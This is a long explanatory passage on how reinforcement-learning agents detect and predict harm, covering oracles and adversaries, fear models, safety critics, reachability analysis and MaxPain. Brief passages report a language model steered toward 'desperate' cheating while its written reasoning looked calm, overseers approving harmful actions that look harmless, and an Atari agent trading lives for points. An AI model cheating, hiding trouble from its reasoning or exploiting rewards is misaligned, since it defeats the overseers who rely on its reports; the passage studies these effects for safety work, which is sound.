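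Subtracting the signal from the reward slowed learning. Total error over training was about 44 per cent higher than with reward alone, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Arms that received the signal as an input ended with about 31 per cent less positioning error than arms trained on reward alone. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues count this as an improvement, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Arms that received the signal as an input and also lost reward for it still learned more slowly than arms trained on reward alone.

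One possible reason is that an arm sometimes has to bend close to its limit to reach a target, so the penalty discouraged some correct movements. The experiment also provides little evidence about detecting real damage, because the researchers computed the signal from joint angles that the network already received. The signal therefore added no new information about the arm's condition, and a hammer blow to an arm in the middle of its range would not have triggered it.

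A robot can detect some unforeseen damage by comparing its sensor readings with the readings it expected. Mahajan proposes this for robots that repeat stereotyped movements, such as picking up an object and putting it down. The robot learns which readings normally go with each movement, and a large deviation indicates a fault. He also demonstrates isolating the fault and correcting for it.

Suppose the delivery robot's wheel motor normally draws 3 amps in a certain corridor and today draws 5. A bearing may be failing, but a heavier parcel or a new carpet could have the same effect. The designer doesn't have to list every possible fault, but does have to decide how large a gap between the predicted and actual current should count as a warning. Gradual damage is harder to catch. If wear adds 0.01 amps a day, the motor takes 200 days to reach 5 amps, and a model that keeps learning will adjust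 its predictions along the way, so the gap stays small. A model that stopped learning at the factory would eventually flag the wear, but it would also flag a change of carpet. Neither model would flag the damage if the robot had scraped the same wall every morning since it was installed. Unexpected sensations are useful evidence of harm, but the robot needs another way to determine whether harm occurred.

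### Judgements by people

People can recognise harms that no sensor was built to measure. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a general way to apply human judgement to catastrophes, which he defined as events too bad to allow even once. One of his examples is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

The proposal relies on an oracle, a judge that can examine any record of an agent's observations and actions and decide whether it is catastrophic. For a simple system, the judge could be a quality analyst. The agent has no time to consult the judge while driving, so training has to turn the judge's decisions into something the agent can use on its own.

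The judge can also assess invented records, so training can begin before the agent has done anything in the real world. Invented records help because real ones contain few examples of rare harms. If a harm happens once in 10,000 trips, a robot that makes 10,000 trips has about a 37 per cent chance of never encountering it, and a classifier that always answered "safe" would be right on 99.99 per cent of trips. The shortage gets worse as the robot gets safer, because a robot that falls half as often collects half as many examples of falls.

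In principle, a program could check every possible record before each run. Whenever it found one in which the agent caused a catastrophe, it would add that record to the training data and start again. In practice, there are too many records to check. With ten possible observations at each step, even a 20-step run has 10²⁰ possible sequences of observations.

Christiano suggested using an adversary, a second program that plays the part of the world and wins if it causes a catastrophe. Before each real run, the agent plays a set number of games against it. Each catastrophe becomes training data, and the real run starts only when the adversary fails to win any game. A weak adversary would give false reassurance, because the real world might produce a situation the adversary never found. Christiano thought the method had serious problems and would not be enough by itself.

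The judge also needs to consider more than the outcome. If anything can happen in the world, a pedestrian might run under the wheels whatever the car does, and no training could prevent it. Under Christiano's definition, a record is catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that it should have coped with them, so the judge has to decide what the agent could have foreseen. This is a sensible rule for training an agent to act well, but a poor one for a harm monitor, which should predict injuries whether or not the agent is to blame.

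A person may also approve a harmful action by a very capable AI system because the action looks harmless. Christiano proposed that a team of people and AI tools, together more competent than the system in training, judge the actions instead. That team would also need a reliable way to recognise harm, so the original problem remains and is harder to solve.

### Harms that leave no survivor

An agent gets no second attempt after a lethal harm, and many training environments, like the delivery robot's, don't penalize such harms. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, borrowed a solution from social animals, whose young can learn fears from their parents. Their agent learned what danger looks like from recorded examples of approaching it.

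The idea was tested in Sidewalk, a simulated 3D street where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. The agent has 150 steps to reach a goal, and walking into the road kills it and ends the run. Reaching the goal earns up to 1 point, and the reward shrinks with each step taken. Dying earns nothing, the same as running out of time.

The researchers prepared 38 short sequences that led towards the fatal edge in three moves, and 38 in which the agent moved in other directions. They trained a network with a memory to tell the two sets apart. It converts three successive images into a list of numbers and measures how closely that list matches the stored examples. While the agent explores, the network estimates the probability that the agent's last three views belong to a dangerous approach. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the program subtracts a fear penalty from the reward. The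 network is a harm monitor, but because its output goes into the reward, the agent still learns from a single total.

With a 2 per cent risk of falling on each trip, the delivery robot would need about 1,900 trips to collect 38 real falls, whereas staging the examples in a simulator takes almost no effort. In a real building, someone would have to know where the deadly places were and record approaches that stopped just short of them.

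Sanchez and colleagues also tried an earlier version of the fear signal that compared single images. The averages come from five training runs of 1,000 episodes each.

| Fear signal | Steps per episode (maximum 150) | Fear penalty per episode | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Single image | 61 | 29.6 | 0.000 |
| Three images, threshold 0.25 | 129 | 6.2 | 0.001 |
| Three images, threshold 0.60 | 135 | 3.6 | 0.000 |
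| Three images, threshold 0.95 | 108 | 9.5 | 0.001 |

With the two lower thresholds, the agent lasted about 14 and 20 steps longer than with no fear signal. The results varied too much to say which of the two was better, and the written discussion is inconsistent. At the highest threshold, episodes were slightly shorter than with no fear signal.

None of these agents learned the task. Their average reward stayed at or near zero, while a method that started from a known good policy earned 0.769. An agent can survive longer by wandering at a safe distance from the road, so longer episodes alone don't show that it learned to reach the goal safely. Since the agents almost never reached the goal, average lengths well below 150 mean that many episodes still ended in the road. The examples gave the agent its first signal of harm without it having to die, but it still died while learning how to respond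 to that signal.

The single-image version shows how a harm signal can backfire. The signal was always on, and its penalty averaged roughly half a point per step. The reward for reaching the goal was at most 1 point, so three steps of penalty exceeded it. The agent lost less by walking into the road early, and the average episode fell to 61 steps.

### Danger signals learned from text

A language model might acquire a danger signal without anyone building one or labelling harms for it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found patterns of internal activity in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotion concepts such as "afraid" and "calm". They call these patterns emotion vectors.

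To check that these patterns responded to more than emotional wording, the researchers used prompts that differed only in a number. In one example, a user reports having taken a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for advice. The researchers measured the patterns just before the model began its reply. Anthropic reports that the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker as the dose rose to life-threatening levels. The doses ranged from 500 to 16,000 milligrams, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Since only the number changed, the model must have drawn on what it had learned about the drug.

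This is close to what a harm monitor does, but emotion vectors such as "afraid" also activate when a text depicts a character feeling that emotion. A ghost story might therefore activate "afraid" when nobody is in danger, while a cheerful description of an unfamiliar hazard might not activate it at all.

The dose test also doesn't show whether "afraid" affects the model's advice. Researchers can test for such effects by steering, which means artificially strengthening or weakening a pattern to see how the model's behavior changes. The steering tests that The Decoder describes used "desperate" and "calm". Strengthening "desperate" led the model to cheat, sometimes while its written reasoning still looked methodical and calm. Weakening "calm" produced emotional outbursts in capital letters. These tests show that such patterns can change behavior, but not that "afraid" makes the model more careful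 about an overdose. For now, the dose test is better evidence that the model represents danger than that it has a working harm monitor. Engineers might still find the "afraid" pattern useful as an input to their own monitor, particularly when the model's written reasoning shows no sign of trouble.

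## How an agent learns to predict harm before it happens

A delivery robot's tilt switch detects a fall down the stairs only after the fall has begun. To avoid falling, the robot has to predict the fall, and it can learn to do this from the states and actions that preceded past falls. It might train a classifier to estimate whether harm will occur within a set number of time steps, or learn a value function that estimates expected future harm. Either prediction depends on the period it covers and on which actions the robot is assumed to take during that period.

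### Why a network forgets a danger

A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q-values with a neural network instead of a table. A table has a separate entry for each state and action, so the robot's estimates for the stairwell don't change until it goes back there. A network uses the same weights for every state, so an update for one state also shifts the estimates for others.

*Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) showed that a deep Q-network (DQN) agent can forget its worst mistakes. A DQN trains on small random batches from a memory of past steps. Early in training, this memory contains many accidents, but they become rare once the agent learns to avoid them. The network then gets almost no correction for states the agent no longer visits, and its value estimates for those states can drift until the agent goes back and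 has the accident again.

Suppose the delivery robot stores its last 10,000 steps, and only two of them were on the landing beside the stairs. With batches of 32 steps, about one update in 156 includes the landing. The other updates train the network to associate corridors with deliveries, and the landing looks a lot like a corridor. Storing every step would only delay the problem, because accidents would still make up a shrinking share of the memory.

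The simplest demonstration is a game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, and each move shifts the player 0.01 up or down the slope, plus random noise. The reward at each step equals the position, but going past either end is fatal. The player should climb when low and turn back near the top. A DQN learned this quickly, but with further training it began to move up from every position and fell off again.

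### The fear model

Lipton and colleagues added a fear model, a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps (the fear radius). The designer must supply a detector that recognises a catastrophe after it happens, but the designer doesn't need to know which states lead to one.

With a fear radius of 3, the program stores the last three states before each fall in a danger buffer. It stores the earlier states of that run, along with states from stretches without a fall, in a safe buffer. After every step, it updates the fear model on a batch drawn half from each buffer, so danger states make up half of the examples even when falls become rare. Danger states are labelled 1 and safe states 0.

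The fear model's output, F, lies between 0 and 1. It changes the agent's behavior through the target, the figure that each update moves the Q-value towards:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

The fear factor λ is the number of points the agent loses for entering a state with F = 1 or for reaching a catastrophe. The program raises λ gradually from zero because training with a wide fear radius was more stable that way. The agent still takes the action with the highest Q-value, so F becomes part of an overall evaluator, like the fear penalty in Sidewalk.

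Balanced batches keep dangerous states in the training data, but they also stop F from being a true probability, so the fear factor λ can't be read as the penalty for a fall. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 trips past the stairs, with 20 falls and ten states to a trip. The danger buffer then holds 60 states, a third of them the landing. The safe buffer holds about 9,800, a tenth of them the landing. In a balanced batch, the landing therefore carries the danger label about 77 per cent of the time (0.333 ÷ 0.433), although only 2 per cent of crossings end in a fall. With λ at 100, the robot would lose about 77 points each time it stepped on the landing, whereas the expected loss from a 2 per cent chance of a 100-point fall is 2 points.

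Lipton and colleagues proved that if the best policy is in danger states with probability at most ε, adding the fear model lowers the best attainable average reward per step by at most λε. F is at most 1, so the penalty lowers the original best policy's average reward by at most λε. The policy that is best under the penalty has a penalised score at least as high as the original policy's, and its real reward is never lower than its penalised score.

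In Adventure Seeker, where λ was 40 and no step earns more than 1 point, an ε of 0.001 limits the loss to 0.04 points per step. An ε of 0.05 gives a limit of 2 points, which is more than the agent can earn in a step, so the bound is uninformative. The same is true for the delivery robot if its best route goes past the stairs. The bound also assumes that F is zero outside the danger states. If F is instead learned from N examples, the bound gains an error term of roughly 3,200 × V/N, where V measures how flexible the classifier is. Since F can't be wrong by more than 1, that term is uninformative until N is thousands of times larger than V. The bound limits only the lost reward, not the number of catastrophes.

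The experiments give more direct support. In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, ordinary DQNs ended up failing at a constant rate, and agents with a fear model did far better. Their results depended heavily on the fear radius. In early trials with a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model warned only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues raised the radius to 20 and found that the best radius was often wider than their knowledge of the task suggested.

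The fear model, with a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5, raised the score on each of three Atari games. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary DQN never scored within the time allowed. In Seaquest, however, the agent with a fear model lost lives about as often as the one without. Lipton and colleagues suspect it had found a way to trade lives for points, which a modest fixed penalty allows.

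It is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from remembering danger. Agents with a fear model lost up to 40 points near a fall in Adventure Seeker, while agents without one lost only the future reward they would have earned. Lipton and colleagues also showed an ordinary DQN its catastrophes more often, but this did not improve its performance. They concluded that the zone around the catastrophe was essential. If so, the advantage may come largely from a penalty that starts several steps before the catastrophe, which a designer could also build into a single reward.

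### The safety critic

The fear model treats the state just before a fall and the state five steps earlier alike. A safety critic grades them, by learning a value function for harm. Let c(s) be 1 if the robot has failed in state s and 0 otherwise, and let failure end the run. If the robot has failed, its risk is 1. If it hasn't, its risk is the average risk at the next step, reduced by a discount factor γ_risk because any failure is now one step further off. Both cases fit in one equation:

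Q_risk(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) · γ_risk · E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

E stands for the average over the next state s′ and the next action a′. The factor 1 − c(s) stops the count at the first failure, which keeps the risk between 0 and 1. Without it, a robot that lay at the foot of the stairs for ten time steps would count as having fallen ten times.

When γ_risk is 1, Q_risk is the probability that the robot ever fails. When γ_risk is smaller, a failure n steps ahead is weighted by γ_riskⁿ. Q_risk then equals the probability that the robot would fail before a random cut-off that has a 1 − γ_risk chance of coming after each step. On average, the cut-off would come after about three steps when γ_risk is 0.7 and after 100 when it is 0.99.

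The critic bases each estimate on the one after it, so it can combine experiences from separate runs. Suppose the robot walks safely from the fork to the landing on Monday and falls after starting from the landing on Tuesday. The critic can raise its estimate at the fork, though no single run led from there to a fall. The fear model can't, because the fork goes into the safe buffer after Monday's run.

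Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained such a critic in a first stage where failure was acceptable, such as a simulation or an easier version of the task. In the second stage, the agent learned a new task while the program blocked any action whose Q_risk exceeded a limit. If every action considered was over the limit, the agent took the one with the lowest Q_risk.

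The method was tested on three simulated tasks. In the first, the agent had to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or taking a longer way round. It fell into the lava in about 1 per cent of its training runs. With a limit of 0.05 it took the long way, and with a limit of 0.2 it crossed the bridge. In the second task, a four-legged robot called Minitaur, which had practised at 0.3 metres per second, learned to run at 0.4. It fell about 5 per cent of the time, and a standard agent fell about three times as often. In the third, a robot hand had to turn a cube. The agent dropped the cube less often than any rival, but the standard agent did the task better.

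These counts exclude the first stage, which lasted between 50,000 and 1 million steps. The method moves failures to a setting where they do less damage, and it helps most when such a setting exists and resembles the real task.

### How far ahead to look

The table gives the ideal output of four monitors when failure is certain after a given number of steps.

| Steps until failure | Fear model, radius 5 | Fear model, radius 20 | Safety critic, γ_risk = 0.7 | Safety critic, γ_risk = 0.99 |
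|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 | under 0.001 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | under 0.001 | 0.61 |

Srinivasan and colleagues set γ_risk to 0.7 for most tasks and 0.65 for the bridge, so harm ten steps away had little effect on their critic's estimates. A short horizon like this makes learning much easier. Each round of updates over all states multiplies the error left from the critic's initial guesses by at most γ_risk. After ten rounds, at most 3 per cent of that error remains at 0.7, but as much as 90 per cent may remain at 0.99, where it could take about 355 rounds to get down to 3 per cent. New errors also build up less with a short horizon. If the network is off by 0.01 at every update, the total error can reach about 0.03 at 0.7, but at 0.99 it can reach 1, the largest error possible in a risk estimate.

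The drawback of a low discount factor is that the warning comes late. Suppose the fork is five steps before the landing, and a fall happens one step after the landing. With a discount factor of 0.7, the estimate for a 2 per cent risk of falling is 0.002 at the fork and 0.014 on the landing. A robot with a limit of 0.01 would take the short route and then stop at the stairs. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate at the fork is 0.019, so the robot would take the long route from the start.

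A discounted risk is also easy to mistake for a probability of failure. The default limit of 0.1 in *Learning to be Safe* does not cap the chance of failure at 10 per cent. At γ_risk = 0.7, an action that makes failure certain seven steps later has a discounted risk of 0.08 and passes. A policy with a 4.7 per cent chance of falling at every step also passes, at 0.099. A robot following that policy would fall after about 21 steps on average, and Minitaur's runs lasted 500 steps.

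Srinivasan and colleagues proved that blocking actions with a risk above the limit keeps the discounted risk below it, but they had to assume that any action that can lead directly to failure does so with a probability above the limit. This excludes both the robot with the 4.7 per cent risk and the stairwell. The proof also assumes that the critic is exact, that the first stage covered every state and action met later, and that each safe state offers at least one safe action. The experiments didn't rely on these assumptions, so the measured fall rates are better evidence than the theorem.

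### Risk under which policy?

A forecast of harm depends on what the robot does next, and the E in the critic's equation leaves that assumption unstated. Suppose the robot usually crosses the landing near the edge, with a 2 per cent chance of falling, but could creep along the wall with a 0.1 per cent chance. On either path, someone running round the corner could knock it down the stairs. The risk on the landing could reasonably be 0.02 if we assume the usual path, 0.001 if we assume the safer one, or 1 if we assume the worst case.

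The figure of 0.02 describes the current policy because the critic averages over the actions the robot takes. A supervisor who wants to know what will happen if nobody intervenes needs this figure, but it goes out of date whenever the policy changes.

The figure of 0.001 describes the safest policy available. To learn it, the critic replaces the average over a′ with the lowest value among the next actions:

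Q_safest(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) · γ_risk · E[min Q_safest(s′, a′)]

The lowest estimated risk across the available actions shows whether the robot can still avoid harm if it acts correctly from then on. A robot that waited for this figure to rise would change course at the last moment. The minimum also tends to be too low, because it favors actions whose risk the network has underestimated. If ten actions each have a true risk of 0.1, and the estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest estimate will be about 0.02 on average.

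The figure of 1 describes the worst case, regardless of how unlikely the collision is. Heger's 1994 rule, which Lipton and colleagues describe, applies the same worst-case approach to total reward. It lowers an estimate whenever a result is worse than expected and never raises it again. After one fall, the robot would value the short route at 0 and never use it again, even for a much larger prize. MaxPain, a design with separate values for reward and punishment, instead assumes the worst about the agent's own later actions.

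Reachability analysis, which comes from control engineering, combines the second and third approaches. It asks whether the robot can stay out of a forbidden region whatever its surroundings do. Let m(s) be the margin of safety, such as the distance in metres from the top stair, with negative numbers past the edge. The value of a state is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it acts as well as possible:

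V(s) = min { m(s), max V(s′) }

The maximum is over the robot's actions. If the floor may be slippery or someone may push the robot, the engineer uses the worst next state that each action could lead to. A negative V means the robot has no guaranteed way to avoid a fall.

Suppose the robot is 0.4 metres from the edge, moving towards it at 1 metre per second, and its brakes can slow it by 1 metre per second every second. It needs 0.5 metres to stop, so V is −0.1 and the fall is already unavoidable, though the robot is still on the landing. At half the speed it needs 0.125 metres, so V is 0.275. If the floor might be slippery enough to halve the braking, V drops to 0.15. The monitor doesn't need an arbitrary time horizon, because it takes the smallest margin over the whole future and counts a fall in full however far off it is.

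Exact calculation is possible only for simple systems. A grid with 100 points for each of six quantities, such as position and speed in three directions, has a trillion cells. In 2019, Fisac and colleagues connected reachability analysis with reinforcement learning so that an agent could estimate these values from experience. A learned estimate lacks the guarantee of an exact one. A margin in metres also doesn't indicate how likely a fall is, so a designer can't use it to set an insurer's limit of one fall in a hundred trips.

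### Critics trained on different policies

A critic that predicts harm under the current policy has to learn from that policy's behavior. Srinivasan and colleagues noticed that old data can make a critic overestimate danger. Early in training, the agent acts almost at random, so even a cautious first step is often followed by a reckless one and a fall. The critic then learns to rate the cautious step as dangerous. They therefore collected the critic's training data with a policy that already avoided actions the critic rated too risky, and kept only recent runs.

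The training is circular because the critic shapes the policy used to train it. This caused problems early on, when the critic predicted that most actions would fail and rejected safe ones. The implementation therefore departed from the theory and computed the critic's targets with actions from the unrestricted policy.

Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that a pessimistic critic can be the better one. Their simulated robot had to reach a target among obstacles. When a safety critic's estimate for the robot's chosen action went above a threshold, a recovery policy took over and steered it away, as in an earlier method called Recovery RL. They compared three monitors for triggering the switch:

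- a critic trained on a robot that moved at random;
- the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a real robot would not normally know;
- a critic trained on the recovery policy itself, as that policy learned to avoid obstacles.

The random robot's critic led to more reward and fewer collisions than the distance did, and the recovery policy's critic did worst on both measures. Maps of the estimates suggest why. The random robot's critic estimated a risk that fell smoothly in every direction away from an obstacle, while the recovery policy's critic gave uneven estimates. A robot that is good at avoiding obstacles rarely hits them, so it supplies few examples of danger. Most places are also fairly safe for such a robot, but they are less safe for the task policy, which is less careful and is the one the critic is meant to protect.

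More surprisingly, the random robot's critic beat the true distance. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the critic taking the robot's action into account. A robot half a metre from a wall is in little danger if it is driving away. Sanchez and colleagues make a related point about fear signals that respond to a single image. Other cars are a potential danger to a self-driving car, but a car that only minimised its exposure to them could never join traffic.

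The recovery policy could also leave the robot stuck at the boundary when an obstacle stood between it and its target, because the task policy pushed forward while the recovery policy pushed back. Wang and colleagues added a reward for choosing actions close to the recovery policy's when the risk was high. They then tested the trained task policies with the recovery policy switched off and found that the robot had learned some caution. A policy trained with no protection had an average collision cost of 15.8. Training with the recovery policy reduced this to 8.0, and adding the better version of the extra reward reduced it to 4.3, while the task reward stayed between 22 and 24.

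The ranking of the critics comes from one environment and probably depends on the task. A wheeled robot moving at random visits both safe and dangerous places, but a four-legged robot moving at random is likely to fall over whatever it does first. A critic trained on the four-legged robot would rate almost every action as dangerous, which is close to the problem Srinivasan and colleagues were trying to avoid with Minitaur.

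### Predicting the next half second

Like the fear model, the critic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) is trained to predict whether failure will come within a set number of steps. It predicts whether a simulated four-legged robot will stay up for the next H steps. The horizon is "receding" because this window moves forward with the robot.

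The program labels each state by checking whether the robot fell within the next H steps. The labels don't depend on the critic's other estimates, so errors can't build up from step to step as they can in a safety critic with a long horizon. Later failures count for less in training, with a weight of 0.95ⁿ for a failure n steps ahead, because a fall 25 steps after a stumble may have had another cause. Training also penalizes the critic if its safety score drops too suddenly from a safe state to the next, which encourages gradual warnings. The program then adjusts the robot's actions slightly whenever the predicted safety falls too fast.

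Ju and colleagues also faced the forgetting problem. As the robot improves, falls become rare and the critic can forget what leads to them. They therefore keep unsafe examples in a separate long-term buffer and draw 80 per cent of each batch from it, compared with half for the original fear model. They also train five critics and rely on the higher risk estimates, deliberately overestimating the risk to guard against overconfidence.

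Labels in a long memory can go out of date, and the fear model has this problem too. The robot may now be able to recover from a stumble that made it fall early in training, but the old example is still labelled unsafe. Srinivasan and colleagues discarded old runs to keep the critic up to date, at the risk of it forgetting what it had learned from them. If a good enough simulator exists, replaying old failures in it with the current policy and relabelling them might avoid both problems.

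The choice of horizon again made a large difference. Ju and colleagues trained the robot on flat ground, then tested it there and on uneven ground, with stronger pushes than in training. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best overall. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious, so it interfered more and the robot achieved less. The robot sometimes also fell more often, because the corrections became too restrictive. It is unclear why the list of settings gives the horizon as 5 steps.

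The new critic was compared with SafeFall, a fall predictor for humanoid robots that Meng and colleagues published in 2025. SafeFall's training labels mark only the last tenth of a second before a fall as unsafe, which is enough time to start a protective landing. On flat ground, the new critic warned an average of 30 steps before a fall, and SafeFall 12. On uneven ground, the figures were 25 and 17. The new critic missed fewer falls (8 per cent against 17 on flat ground) but raised more false alarms (7 per cent against 2). The labels probably explain much of the difference in timing, since SafeFall wasn't trained to warn half a second ahead.

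If the critic had a 25-step horizon, a state 30 steps before a fall should count as safe, so an alarm there is premature by the critic's own definition. A critic that was just generally cautious could produce the same average warning time. The accuracy figures don't rule this out, because they are inconsistent. A critic that missed 8 per cent of unsafe cases and wrongly flagged 7 per cent of safe ones should have been right about 92 per cent of the time, but the reported accuracy is 62 per cent. The results for the whole system are more convincing. Under strong pushes, robots using the new critic stayed up more often than robots using SafeFall's predictor in the same role, although there was little difference when the disturbance was random noise in the robot's own movements.

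## Learning reward and punishment as two separate values

The fear model and the safety critic learn from a record of catastrophes and leave everything else in the ordinary reward. MaxPain, which Elfwing and Seymour proposed in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* (2017), instead splits all of an agent's feedback into gains and losses and learns a value function for each. They argued for the split because an agent that learns best-case predictions, as in Q-learning, does not always behave as safely as it could. They also noted that brains may keep punishment separate partly because neurons have trouble representing negative quantities, a reason that would not apply to robots.

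### Two values and two ways of looking ahead

If R is the reward at one step, MaxPain divides it into a gain and a loss:

r₊ = max(R, 0), r₋ = min(R, 0)

A reward of 10 gives a gain of 10 and no loss. A reward of −10 gives no gain and a loss of −10. In its Q-learning form, MaxPain then updates two values after every step:

Q₊(s, a) ← Q₊(s, a) + α₊ [ r₊ + γ₊ max Q₊(s′, a′) − Q₊(s, a) ]

Q₋(s, a) ← Q₋(s, a) + α₋ [ r₋ + γ₋ min Q₋(s′, a′) − Q₋(s, a) ]

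The agent calculates the gain value as if it will take the most rewarding action next, and the loss value as if it will take the most harmful one. It combines the two values to choose an action, so a large expected loss counts against a large expected gain.

If both values averaged over the same policy's next actions, used the same discount factor and had equal weight, Q₊ + Q₋ would equal the ordinary value, because adding up gains and losses separately gives the same total as adding them up together. Any effect of the split must therefore come from the min, different discount factors or unequal weights.

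Suppose the delivery robot is in a corridor that leads to a landing and then to the top step of a staircase. On the top step, it can deliver the parcel through a door, which earns 10 points, or step forward and fall, which loses 10. Either action ends the run. The outcomes of the robot's actions don't depend on chance, so it falls only if it chooses to step forward.

After its first fall, a robot that learns only one value estimates stepping forward at −10. If it has not yet tried the door, its estimate for the door is still 0. The max of the two is 0, so the landing's value does not reflect the fall. Once the robot finds the door, the max is 10, and the landing's value rises to 0.9 × 10 = 9, still with no trace of the loss. In MaxPain, taking the min preserves the −10, and the loss spreads back to earlier squares one at a time.

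| Square | One value, γ = 0.9 | Gains, γ₊ = 0.9 | Losses, γ₋ = 0.9 | Losses, γ₋ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top step | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Landing | 9 | 9 | −9 | −5 |
| Corridor | 8.1 | 8.1 | −8.1 | −2.5 |

The loss value therefore gives an early warning that the single value lacks, and a smaller γ₋ confines that warning to states closer to the danger. But the warning can also stop the robot from making its delivery. With γ₋ = 0.5 and equal weights, continuing from the landing scores 9 − 5 = 4, while returning to the corridor scores 7.29 − 1.25 = 6.04, so the robot turns back even though it could have made the delivery without risk. It continues from the landing only if a point of loss counts for less than about 0.46 points of gain.

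A limit on losses would work better here than a sum. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* suggests that a separate punishment system could set a lower bound on losses. If the robot refuses any action with a loss value below −6 and otherwise follows the gains, it reaches the top step, rejects the fatal step and uses the door. With γ₋ = 0.9, the same limit would keep it out of the landing, because walking there from the corridor has a loss value of −8.1.

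### Tests in grid worlds

Elfwing and Seymour tested MaxPain in a grid world and in a delayed version of mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They reported substantially better early exploration and learning, and much safer behavior.

Wang and Uchibe (2024) later isolated the effect of the min in *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*. They calculated the values for a U-shaped maze of 9 by 9 squares in which the only feedback was a loss of 0.1 for hitting a wall. With a max, every square had a value of 0, because an agent can always avoid the walls from then on. With a min and a discount factor of 0.9, squares beside a wall had a value of −1, the next ones −0.9 and the safest −0.81. The −1 is the discounted total for an agent that hits the wall at every step forever, since 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1.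 These values measure how close the agent is to a wall, but they are far too pessimistic as a forecast of its losses.

Wang and Uchibe also let agents learn this maze by trial and error. In a single run, the agent with the max wandered at random throughout. The agent with the min, which chose the least painful actions, reached the goal quickly at first but later spent long periods in two safe squares. This is reasonable when the goal gives no reward.

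Fujita, Yagishita and colleagues (2020), in *Computational Characteristics of the Striatal Dopamine System Described by Reinforcement Learning*, compared a slightly modified MaxPain with a standard learner with one value. They used five grid worlds of 20 by 20 squares, each with an easily reached goal worth 1 point and a goal worth 2 points at the end of a narrow passage. An agent that hit a wall lost 1 point and stayed where it was. They ran each learner 50 times in every grid, with 500 episodes per run. MaxPain's discount factor was 0.95 for gains and 0.5 for losses.

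MaxPain at first hit the walls as often as the standard learner, which does not fit well with the claim of safer early exploration. Its wall hits then fell quickly, and in the long run it hit the walls least often. The standard learner earned the most reward per step. MaxPain earned less because, much as in the robot's retreat from the landing, the worst-case losses kept values low all along the narrow passage, even after hundreds of episodes, so the agent had less incentive to go for the 2-point goal.

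It is unclear how much of the drop in wall hits required a second value. With a discount factor of 0.5, the worst-case loss from hitting a wall repeatedly is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 points, so MaxPain in effect used a larger penalty than the standard learner's 1 point. Fujita and colleagues did not test a standard learner with a 2-point penalty, which might also have hit walls less often while collecting somewhat less reward.

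Fujita and colleagues also tested a third learner, OVaRLAP, which applied what it learned in one square to nearby squares. It hit fewer walls in the early episodes than either of the other two learners and reached the goals in fewer steps. OVaRLAP also keeps positive and negative learning separate, but they credit its safe exploration mainly to the fast generalisation. After one collision, its value estimates for neighbouring wall squares fell too. A single value function could generalise in the same way.

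### Between the best case and the worst

Deep MaxPain extended the method with neural networks. It also turns each value into a policy and mixes the two policies' action probabilities, whereas the earlier method added the values. One policy favors actions with high gains and the other favors actions with small losses. The loss value still learns from the lowest next-action value, so the agent learns what the most harmful behavior would be and favors the opposite actions.

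Wang and Uchibe developed this into soft Deep MaxPain, which replaces the max and the min with one adjustable rule:

M(Q) = (1/η) ln [ average over actions of exp(ηQ(a)) ]

M is close to the larger of the two estimates when η is large and positive, close to the smaller when η is large and negative, and close to their plain average when η is near 0. The rule comes from maximum-entropy learning, which adds a bonus for keeping the policy random. On the top step, before the robot has tried the door, the two estimates are 0 and −10, so M is about −0.7 when η is 1, −5 when η is close to 0, and −9.3 when η is −1.

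A single value can pass some of the warning back if it averages instead of taking the best case. Wang and Uchibe saw this on a chain of 21 squares with a small loss at each end. A negative η spread the losses furthest, but a small positive η also lowered the values near the ends. This weakens the case for a separate loss value, because the comparison with a hard max understates how informative a single value can be.

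The main test used a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser range finder, in three mazes. The robot earned 5 points for reaching the goal and lost 0.5 for each collision. Wang and Uchibe compared soft Deep MaxPain with Deep MaxPain, an ordinary DQN and soft Q-learning, which applies the averaging rule to a single value. They trained each method five times and measured the robot's path length and how often it collided. They reported that soft Deep MaxPain performed better.

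However, the discount factors differed. The methods with one value used 0.9, whereas the MaxPain methods used 0.99 for gains and 0.9 for losses. For a robot 30 steps from the goal, 5 points are worth 0.21 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 3.70 with 0.99. Part of the advantage may therefore have come from the higher discount factor for gains. Splitting the values has the benefit of allowing different horizons for gains and losses, but a fair comparison also needs a single-value method with a discount factor of 0.99. Wang and Uchibe noted that the ranking of the methods was sensitive to such settings.

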